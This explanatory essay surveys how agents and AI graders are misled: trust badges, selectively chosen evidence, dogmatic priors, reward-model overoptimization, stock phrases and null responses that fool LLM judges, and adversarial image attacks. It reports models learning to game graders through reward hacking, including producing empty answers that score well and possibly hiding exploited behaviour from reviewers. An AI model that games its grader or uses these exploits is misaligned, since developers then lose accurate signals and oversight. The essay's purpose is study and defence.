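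Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that a real trust badge was a slightly bad sign about the websites that displayed it. TRUSTe certified websites for a fee and let them display its seal to reassure visitors. Edelman examined about half a million of the most visited sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's automated systems gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware. Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity, and when he compared only sites complex enough to fail such tests.

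TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected this conclusion in its reply to an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes first. That may be true, but a site could send its registrants hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Part of the problem is therefore that visitors took the seal to mean something it did not certify. An agent that had learned to associate the seal with safety would make the same mistake.

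The seal seems to have started out better. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 1.8% of those certified in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. This is only a rough history, because Edelman judged the old lists by the sites' later behaviour. He suggests that some users are slow learners, who judge a seal by the sites that carried it in the past. Later sites then benefit from the reputation of the early, respectable ones. A model whose weights stay fixed after training is a slow learner in the same sense.

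The Better Business Bureau evaluated each applicant for its rival privacy seal in detail, and only 3 of the 287 sites in the sample with that seal were untrustworthy. Three failures are too few to prove much, but the difference makes sense, because a seal is informative only while it is harder for bad sites to get than for good ones. The Bureau had issued only 631 of these certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

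Edelman also notes that a firm can show a seal to some visitors at random, hide it from others and compare the results. A seller could do the same with shopping agents to learn how much they trust the seal, without access to their internals.

These seals were aimed at people, but language models also trust some names more than others. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust* (2026), models selected news stories, and merely swapping the outlets' names between stories noticeably changed which ones they chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet failed to override the effect. Anyone who can attach a trusted name to his own text can therefore borrow that trust. (A seller can also invent a concept about which the model has no prior at all.)

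### True evidence that somebody selected

An attacker can mislead an agent with genuine test results by leaving out the unfavorable ones, as a seller might do with sincere customer reviews. Suppose one kettle in five is good, and a good kettle passes a safety test 90% of the time while a bad one passes 50% of the time. The seller presents three passes. If he ran only three tests, these results raise the chance that the kettle is good from 20% to 59%.

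But suppose the attacker ran ten tests, planning to present three passes if he got them. A good kettle will almost certainly pass at least three, and a bad one will do so 95% of the time. The three passes therefore raise the chance that the kettle is good to only 21%, but an agent that treats them as a random sample still estimates it at 59%.

The Monty Hall puzzle is a well-known example of the same error. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. The probability that the car is behind door 2 is now 2/3, although the two remaining doors may seem equally likely. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3 and might have picked door 3 half the time. He is therefore twice as likely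 to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, use this puzzle and others to explain when an agent can safely ignore how somebody chose its evidence. The report it receives must be equally likely in every situation that fits the report. Monty Hall's choice violates this condition, because the chance is 100% in one situation and 50% in the other. The seller violates it too, by showing only passing test results. They show that the condition holds rather rarely.

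When updating on the content of a message alone gives the wrong answer, the agent also has to consider what the sender would have said in each situation. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the error to applying Bayes' rule, which is sound, to too small a set of possibilities. The larger set is harder to use because the agent has to know the sender's rule for choosing what to say. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, if the contestant picks door 1 and the host always opens door 3 when he can, then seeing him open door 3 leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely. A contestant might learn the host's rule by watching the show, but a shopping agent may meet a seller only once, and the seller has good reason to hide his rule.

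### Assuming the worst about what is missing

Knowing what the sender wants is sometimes reason enough to question what a message leaves out. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost, including purchase and fuel. A sensible customer will wonder whether he has other charts that he chose not to show.

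In papers published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out where this suspicion leads. Suppose every seller runs ten tests, cannot forge a pass, and may show as many passes as he likes. A seller with ten passes shows all ten. A buyer who sees fewer knows that at least one test failed, so a seller with nine passes shows all nine to avoid being mistaken for someone with eight. The same reasoning applies to eight passes, and so on down. Every seller reveals everything because, as *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains, the buyer assumes the worst about anything a seller conceals.

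An agent that reasons this way treats three passes as three passes and seven failures. It then puts the chance that the kettle is good at about one in 50,000, compared with the naive agent's 59%.

This protection depends on the agent knowing that there were ten tests. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), full disclosure breaks down when the buyer is unsure how much evidence the seller has and the seller cannot prove that he has no more. An honest seller who ran only three tests can't prove that there was no fourth, so a buyer who always assumes the worst will treat him unfairly. A buyer who gives sellers the benefit of the doubt will sometimes believe one who is hiding a test. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists other obstacles, including the cost of disclosing evidence and claims that the buyer can only partly verify.

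Another obstacle matters especially for shopping agents, which often just decide whether to buy. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that sellers can hide some of what they know when buyers have a limited number of actions. Suppose kettles are worth any whole number of dollars from $1 to $10, all equally common, and the price is $5. The average kettle is worth $5.50, so a buyer who knows nothing buys. The seller of a $10 kettle gains nothing by proving its quality, because he makes the sale anyway. If he stays silent, the seller of a $1 kettle can also stay silent and make the sale.

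A seller with personal data can also choose which true facts to show each buyer. In the model in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019), the effects depend partly on whether buyers are wary of this, and both the seller and the buyers can benefit.

All these results concern idealised buyers. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how six recent language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, treat a sender with unknown motives. In one task, the model had to find the best of four listings for the same item, taken from real classified advertisements, and avoid a scam. Other tasks involved finding a safe download and choosing a repair for insecure code. GPT-5, which had the right answer, sent the model advice, which the model's instructions described as suggestions from an external adviser.

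Without advice, the models' average success rates were between 67% and 74%. Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and by 46.1 points in the shopping tasks. Helpful advice raised it by 19.9 points. The test included only ten shopping tasks, ten coding tasks and four download tasks, but the drop was large and occurred in every model.

When the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, every model's average rating was below zero for malicious advice and above zero for helpful advice. Although being asked for a rating may itself make a model think harder, the models seem able to judge advice reasonably well and then fail to use that judgment.

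Robinson and colleagues therefore built a program around the model that collects these ratings and uses Bayes' rule to update an estimate of the adviser's usefulness. The program compares this estimate with the model's own ability at the task to decide whether to use the advice. This helped restore the lost performance while keeping most of the benefit of good advice, so modelling the sender seems to help in practice as well as in theory. But the malicious adviser was free to lie, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can detect when someone has selectively presented true evidence.

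### Beliefs that the agent never tests

If the agent in the badge example learns from its purchases, it will soon discover its mistake, because it expects 82 of every 100 sellers with a badge to be good and finds that 20 are.

The agent's belief about sellers *without* a badge is harder to correct. In the original marketplace, only 2 of the 78 sellers without one (2.6%) were good, so the agent learned to avoid them. Once nearly every seller has bought a badge, 2 of the 10 still without one (20%) are good. They are now as likely to be good as the sellers with badges, but the agent doesn't learn this because it never buys from them.

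Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such a belief can last even in AIXI, the ideal agent that gives some probability to every computable environment. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards. The construction goes as follows, with one set of numbers filled in:

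1. Choose any policy that a computer could carry out, however poor. Call it the routine.
2. Take an ordinary prior for AIXI, which covers all computable environments.
3. Define a special environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the routine. The first time the agent departs from it, the reward drops to zero forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.
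4. Give this special environment 10/11 of the total weight, and the ordinary prior 1/11.
5. Compare the agent's options. Departing from the routine is worth nothing in the special environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the agent expects more than 0.1 from the routine, it follows the routine.

Further experience doesn't change the agent's beliefs while it follows the routine, because the special environment and the ordinary prior predict exactly the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 10/11 and 1/11. Only departing from the routine could show which is right. An agent that expects 0.15 from one lever will never try another that would yield 0.9. It departs only if the routine's expected reward falls so low that the agent has little to lose.

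In a prediction task, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI guess only a third of the bits correctly, while coin tosses would get half. A system that only predicts, without choosing actions, would recover because it receives the same data whatever it believes. But AIXI's actions determine what it sees, so it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but may not learn what other actions would have led to.

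*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments. One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward, which does well at prediction because threats of future punishment can't deter it. An agent is also safe in certain environments where it can always recover from its mistakes, provided it looks further and further ahead.

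The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. With the weights above, it would ignore the threat of hell about one time in eleven. But exploring is dangerous when a threat is real. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an agent designed to explore enough, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An attacker might exploit this too, by presenting a trap as something the agent hasn't tried.

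The theorem shows that an agent can apply Bayes' rule perfectly, gather evidence forever and still keep a ruinous false belief. An attacker would have to plant such a belief in a learned agent through its training data or early experience, perhaps by convincing it that every rival's website carries malware. The theorem doesn't show how easy that would be, because it concerns an agent that no computer can run, with a prior chosen to make it fail.

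### Casper's Achilles Heel hypothesis

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, asks whether even a superintelligent system could have a lasting weakness that an adversary could exploit. His Achilles Heel hypothesis holds that an agent can be highly successful in general and still make obviously bad decisions in situations designed to expose a flaw in how it decides. The flaw must meet four conditions:

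- Implantable: design or training can introduce it.
- Stable: it remains in the system over time.
- Impairing: it causes failures in certain unusual situations.
- Subtle: it does little or no harm in typical ones.

Fresh data could correct the outdated belief about badges, because it is a mistake about sellers. But Casper is interested in mistakes in the reasoning itself. One of his examples is an agent that avoids assigning a prior to a quantity it knows nothing about.

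The agent is offered two envelopes. Each contains at least $8, and one contains twice as much as the other. It picks one at random and may switch before opening it. By symmetry, switching gains nothing on average. But the agent calls the amount in its envelope X, and reasons that the other contains either 2X or X/2, with equal probability whatever X is. The average is

½ × 2X + ½ × X/2 = 5X/4

Since X is at least $8, the agent expects to gain at least $2 by switching, so it pays $1 to switch. It now holds the other envelope, and the same calculation leads it to pay $1 to switch back. The attacker can collect a dollar each time, for as long as the agent has money.

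The mistake is to assume that, whatever amount X the agent holds, the other envelope is equally likely to contain 2X or X/2. Suppose the envelopes contain either $8 and $16 or $16 and $32, with equal probability. An agent holding $8 would gain $8 by switching, one holding $16 would gain $4 on average, and one holding $32 would lose $16. These cases have probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so the average gain is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The apparent profit disappears once the agent has a prior over the amounts with a finite average.

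Casper suggests that training could implant this flaw through textbooks and exercises in frequentist statistics, which treats probabilities as long-run frequencies and has no method for estimating a completely unknown quantity. The flaw might be subtle, because frequentist and Bayesian methods often give similar answers to ordinary problems. He is less confident that it would be stable, because the agent could notice the symmetry argument, which gives the right answer without any prior, and a system that designs a successor might leave the flaw out.

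The paper is a survey and an argument, with no experiments, so it doesn't show that anyone can implant such a flaw in a trained system or that the flaw would last. Casper thinks the hypothesis would be false if AI systems at or above the human level could rarely or never be built with such weaknesses. He also acknowledges that a real system may not consistently follow any single decision theory, so an attacker would have to test it on the bets themselves to find its weaknesses.

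## Why do the options that score best tend to disappoint?

An agent that compares many options using imperfect estimates and picks the one with the highest estimate can end up with an overvalued option, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proposed a correction that works well for chance errors but much less well for errors introduced by a dishonest seller.

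### How choosing the highest score selects for error

A shopping agent might score ten kettles, each worth exactly its price, so that buying any of them gains nothing. Each score is the true gain, zero, plus a random error from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so no single score is biased. But the agent buys the kettle with the highest score, and the highest of ten such errors averages about 1.5. On average, the agent therefore expects to gain about 1.5 and gains nothing. With a hundred kettles the winning score averages about 2.5, and with a thousand, about 3.2.

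The same thing happens when some options really are better than others. The best option's score is right on average, and the highest score is never lower than that score. So the highest score averages at least the best option's true value, and the option the agent picks can't be worth more than that. If errors sometimes push a worse option to the top, the highest score is, on average, higher than the true value of the option picked.

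Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose scores had errors with a standard deviation of 1. When all three options had the same true value, the chosen option's true value was 0.85 below its score on average. When the true values were one standard deviation apart, the agent picked the best option 73% of the time, and the average shortfall was still 0.54. The original paper gave this second shortfall as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The corrected figure shows that the shortfall shrinks more slowly than they had first reported as the options move apart.

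An agent can therefore choose well and still be disappointed. If all the scores are equally reliable, the option with the highest score is still the best guess. The inflated score leads to bad decisions when the agent compares the winner with an option outside the list, such as keeping its money, or when some scores are less reliable than others.

### Shrinking the score towards the prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior. If true values follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and variance σv², and errors follow one with variance σe², then

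posterior mean = score × σv² / (σv² + σe²)

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between options. For the worthless kettles, σv² is zero, so every score shrinks to zero. If the two variances are equal, a score of 4 implies a value of 2. When the agent has both variances right, options that score 4 are worth 2 on average, whether it found them among ten candidates or a million.

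The agent needs a source for those variances. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the whole group of options.

Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first. Suppose σv² is 1. One kettle has a score of 4 from a handful of reviews, with an error variance of 3, so its score shrinks to 1. Another has a score of 2 from hundreds of reviews, with an error variance of 0.25, so its score shrinks only to 1.6. The agent should therefore buy the second kettle.

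All this assumes that errors are random. Suppose a seller has a kettle worth −1, so the buyer loses by buying it, and can make it score 4. An agent that assumes equal variances halves the score and values the kettle at 2, which is 3 too high. If the seller wants it valued at 10, he makes it score 20. Halving every score has the same weakness as reducing the probability of a mugger's promise by a constant factor, because the attacker can name a larger number.

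The agent does better if its prior allows for forgery. With both variances at 1, only about one honest option in 2,000 scores within 0.05 of 4. If one option in a hundred is a forgery scoring 4 and worth −1, then about 95% of the options with that score are forgeries, and their average value is about −0.85. The agent should therefore prefer a kettle that scores 2, but a seller who works this out will forge a 2 instead. Honest scores of about 2 are common enough to hide his forgeries, and an agent that still expects forgeries to score 4 will value his kettle at 1.

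### Karnofsky's use of the correction against extreme claims

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the same correction to donations in its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.

Karnofsky compares a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would sensibly trust the second more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the average rating, to every beer. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

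He then turns to Pascal's mugging. Value is measured in standard deviations of what a person's actions usually achieve, so σv is 1, and the prior mean is assumed to be zero. Someone claims that paying him is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The posterior mean is then X/(X² + 1). When X is large, this is just under 1/X, so the expected value of the mugger's offer falls as he promises more.

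This result depends on how the error grows with the claim. The table shows the posterior mean for the same claims under three assumptions about the error's standard deviation.

| Claim X | Error of 1 | Error of √X | Error of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | about 1 | 0.000001 |

Karnofsky's assumption, in the last column, is reasonable when a stranger offers no evidence. But a mugger who presents a detailed calculation, or a forged study with narrow margins of error, may persuade the agent that the error in its estimate is small. The agent then moves towards the first column, where exaggeration again helps the mugger.

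The philosopher Toby Ord objected, in the comments, that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior (one in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed) suits Pascal's mugging. A normal prior makes enormous values almost impossible from the start, so using one assumes much of what Karnofsky wants to show. Karnofsky answered that he found such a prior more reasonable here than Ord did, and that most of his argument didn't depend on it. Ord also pointed out that the post criticises people for feeding raw estimates into the expected-value rule and leaves the rule itself intact.

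Shrinkage can have odd effects on very low estimates. In Russell's continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal learns that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and that he can't tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, his chance of facing an honest mugger is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶ and the mugger offers what looks like a 50% profit, the offer is worth only 0.75 of his wallet. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much to make the deal look equally good, and it is then worth about 7,500 wallets. So Pascal should plan to refuse the muggers who seem more likely to be honest and pay the ones who seem less likely. He could avoid this by ignoring his uninformative guesses, but an agent whose guesses carry some information can't ignore them entirely.

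Karnofsky also noticed that if donors give to whichever charity has the highest raw estimate, however shaky, a charity does best by announcing an ambitious programme and disclosing nothing that might lower its estimate. Donors who discount vague claims remove that incentive.

### Training a model to please a grader

Developers who train language models may search through far more options than a thousand kettles. They have a grader score the answers, and then adjust the model to produce whatever scores well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer.

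*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far optimization against a reward model can go before it backfires. Because human judgments were too expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its score counted as the true value. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and served as graders.

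The researchers then optimised against the graders in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the grader picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. Both methods raised the true score at first and then lowered it, while the grader's own score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the true gain followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the grader. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

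Larger graders, and graders with more training data, allowed more optimisation before the decline. Graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, though the researchers tried only two sizes. These models belong to the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a grader.

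Later work found the same pattern with newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter grader as the true standard and trained smaller graders on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

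In Aouad and colleagues' simplified model, a grader trained on M comparisons has information about at most 2M answers. At most, it can find the best of those 2M, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Real graders generalise to answers they haven't seen, but the formula from the simplified model still fitted the experiments closely. (For the smallest grader, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.) Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the model being trained move further from its starting point only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data grows, because moving it further risks optimising for the grader's mistakes.

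### Why rare, huge errors are worse

The optimiser's curse alone does not explain why the true score *falls*. With normal errors, a higher score still predicts a higher true value, though the gain is smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues derive the shrinkage formula for their graders and point out that it predicts a steady rise in the true score. So either the errors were not normal or something else contributed to the fall.

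The errors may have a heavy tail, so very large errors are much more common than they would be in a normal distribution. In this example, the options' true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, but a fault raises one score in a thousand, at random, by between a hundred and a million. The table shows the average true value of the highest-scoring option.

| Options compared | Normal errors only | With rare faults |
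|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When an agent chooses among ten options, a rare fault that inflates scores hardly matters because it probably hasn't affected any of them. Among ten thousand, it has almost certainly affected several, and the agent picks the option whose score is most inflated. That option's true value is no better on average than that of one picked at random, so the larger search has removed all the benefit of using the scores.

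Someone who tested the grader on a hundred randomly chosen options would probably find no fault. Capping scores at 20 wouldn't help, because the faulty options would still tie for first place. Discarding every option that scores above 20 would help, since no honest option scores that high, but an attacker can keep a forged option's score below whatever limit the agent uses.

In the table, the average value falls only to zero because the faults affect good and bad options alike. It can fall below zero if the features that wrongly raise an option's score also make the option worse. Gao and colleagues think something like this caused most of the decline they saw. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the grader learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and at those lengths adding more no longer helps and may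 do harm.

### Empty answers that win high marks

Language models now do much of the grading because they are cheaper than people. Developers use them to compare models on public benchmarks and to provide scores during training.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested three such benchmarks with a "null model", a program that gives the same response to every question. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after an adjustment for answer length, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These scores would have put it among the top-ranked models. The researchers designed the response to cheat, so the result shows what an attacker can achieve but is little evidence of how judges treat ordinary bad answers.

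The attacks in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) needed far less design, even though the judges had an easier job. They were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response agreed with it. The researchers submitted ten trivial responses, including a single punctuation mark and stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. Across five reasoning benchmarks, judges accepted such responses as correct up to 80% of the time. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) puts the highest rates at 80–90% and includes OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the affected models. These rates are worst cases, not averages, and newer judges may do better.

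A plausible explanation is that such phrases usually came before a real solution in the text the judges learned from. They would then be like the trust badge in the marketplace, which was good evidence until people started showing it just to look trustworthy.

According to the survey, training can also lead a language model to exploit this weakness without anyone intending it. When a judge of this kind supplied the reward, the model being trained ended up producing little more than an opening phrase. The training process tried many responses and reinforced the ones that scored well, which included empty ones.

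*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* fixes the fault by training new judges, called Master Reward Models, that resist the trivial responses and still perform well on standard tests. This training deals with the known exploits, but an adaptive attacker, or a model trained against the new judges for long enough, might find others. The survey describes a different weakness, in which cheerful emojis make a judge more likely to classify text as harmless.

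### Turner's case against maximising a grade

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that nobody should build an agent that aims to find plans a grader rates highly. The grader could be a separate model, a simulated human or a formula inside the agent.

They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or she could make him care about choosing plans that *she would rate* as hard work. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. But as the second version gets cleverer, he learns what sways her ratings. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve time near the teacher slightly too highly. Eventually he finds an argument so persuasive that she would give any plan full marks. The first version has no reason to look for such an argument.

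The argument against the second design is that a capable agent can devise so many plans that any grader we could build will badly overrate some of them. An agent that wants only high grades benefits from finding those plans, and the more capable it is, the better it will be at finding them.

A simpler goal doesn't solve this, because some plans would also fool a grader of flower planting. Smith and Winkler's correction doesn't solve it either, since a wide enough search will find options for which the prior or the estimated error is badly wrong. Turner is about 95% confident that we will not train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

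Turner doesn't object to grading an agent during training, as long as it doesn't end up wanting the grades themselves. He prefers an agent that values the outcome and uses rough evaluations to choose among the few plans it thinks of, as people do. His detailed account of how such an agent might think is speculative, and he doesn't report building one.

### Does every capable planner search for exploits?

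Turner's preferred design helps only if a capable agent can plan without searching for errors in its own evaluations. In a separate online discussion about why safe AI systems would need to withstand adversarial inputs, one participant could not think of a realistic design that would avoid such a search. In a typical learned agent, one network proposes actions, a second predicts their consequences, a third estimates how good those consequences are, and a search procedure looks for the actions with the highest estimate. Because the search selects for high estimates, it will tend to find any strange outcome that the third network overrates, even if nobody gave the agent a desire for high estimates.

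Others answered that a planner is a tool that the rest of the agent can use carefully. A person who knows that somebody wrote a book purely to convince her can decide not to read it, or not to trust her reaction to it. Similarly, an agent that understands its own weaknesses could avoid lines of thought that are likely to mislead it.

This disagreement is partly about how much the agent searches. Turner accepts that comparing three research projects carries little risk, and the table of rare faults supports this. The problem arises in very wide searches. But a careful agent still has to know when to stop, and it can't learn that from the scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the grader's score was still climbing after the true score had begun to fall.

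Turner grants that someone who controls what his preferred agent observes could still fool it. A shopping agent that truly cares about finding a good kettle won't look for misleading listings, but sellers will still show it some.

### Can developers repair the grader as they go?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, applies a similar worry to training. Many proposals for making a powerful AI system safe rely on helper systems to grade or check it. If the main system is trained on a helper's score, it learns in part to exploit the helper. The post rates this risk as high for reinforcement learning from human feedback and lower for methods in which the system imitates examples, though it calls these ratings subjective.

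In the discussion of the post, one reader replied that the grader only has to be right about the answers the model currently gives, not every possible answer. If the model finds an exploit, people see it in the answers they review and mark it down, and the grader learns to do the same. With a weak grader, developers need more human feedback, but the reader thought the amount was manageable and falling as models improve.

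A rough calculation by Gao and colleagues supports this. Their formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gain of βd log k if developers retrain the grader k times during training. Retraining reduces the part of the loss that comes from unfamiliar answers, but the ordinary optimiser's curse remains. They derived this result from the formula and did not test it.

The post's defender doubted that people could keep up with the exploits. A moderate number of corrections may be enough if the grader learns a general lesson from each one, but the number could grow exponentially if people have to correct nearly every exploit separately. Before an exploit is corrected, the model might be rewarded for bad behaviour, and later training might teach it to hide that behaviour instead of dropping it. He suggested returning the model to an earlier saved version each time the grader improves, so that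 it never keeps what it learned from an exploit, though he expected this to need much more feedback. The whole method also assumes that reviewers recognise an exploit when they see one, and a model could learn to fool them too.

Another possible solution is direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on people's comparisons. It uses no separate reward model, so the language model has no grader to exploit. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in such methods too. With GPT-4 as the judge, the results fitted the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

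## Are these inputs the same as adversarial examples in image classifiers?

A wide search for high scores tends to find inputs that the grader misjudges. Researchers have studied a similar effect for more than a decade in image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "ostrich". An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a trained model err. Among overvalued inputs, a misleading product listing closely resembles an adversarial example but Pascal's mugging does not, so only some defences carry over.

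### Finding a small change that fools a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They took a picture x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong category l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network pick it:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here f is the network's classification and ‖r‖ is the size of the change. The brightness of every pixel in the altered picture must stay between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. This worked on every picture they tried, in every network they studied, with changes that people could hardly see. In one set of slightly altered photographs, the network labelled every picture an ostrich.

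Random changes do much less damage than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero.

The altered pictures also fooled networks that the search had never used, so an attacker can develop them on their own network. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled a second network with fewer units 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise never fooled it.

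### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained the effect with a very simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "ostrich" if the total is positive.

Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels and the weights have an average size of 0.5, some positive and some negative. The attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change pushes the score up, and together they raise it by

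0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50

A change of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, so a person would probably not notice it. But it would raise a score of −25 to +25. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability it assigns to an ostrich would rise from about 1 in 70 billion to near certainty.

If the attacker had brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out. With every weight at 0.5 or −0.5, the score would typically have moved by about 0.5, a hundredth of the planned shift. The ratio grows with the number of pixels, because the planned shift is proportional to that number and the random shift only to its square root.

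Neural networks are not linear like this, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs are close to linear over short distances, which makes them easier to train. The attacker can then use the network's gradient, a list of how fast its error grows as each pixel gets brighter. He moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

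This single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were larger than in the ostrich pictures (ε was 0.25), but people could still read the digits easily.

The method works, but the theory behind it is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond along the path from a picture to its adversarial version, and found the response less linear there than in a random direction. The arithmetic still shows why many tiny changes can have a large effect, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

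### The same step applied to a value estimate

Nothing in the method requires the score to be a classification error. If an agent's value estimate V varies smoothly with its input, an attacker can raise it in the same way:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of V)

Suppose a shopping agent uses the weights in the example above to estimate a kettle's dollar value from its photograph. With the altered photograph, it values the same kettle at $50 more. Networks that play games also estimate value, and attackers have beaten very strong ones using legal moves rather than altered pixels.

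An attacker who can't see the agent's gradient can instead use the gradient of a model they trained themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier and found that when both misclassified an adversarial digit, the two models gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Product descriptions are harder to alter than photographs because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount and has to search over whole words instead. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) expect language models to have similar weaknesses, with vast numbers of gibberish sequences that make a given next word seem likely. They cite earlier work in which Ganguli and a co-author used adversarial text to get better grades from language models.

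### Pictures of nothing, classified with confidence

An attacker does not have to start from a real picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced "fooling images" that people could not recognise but networks classified with near certainty. They started with meaningless images, changed them at random, and kept a new one whenever it scored higher for some category than any earlier image.

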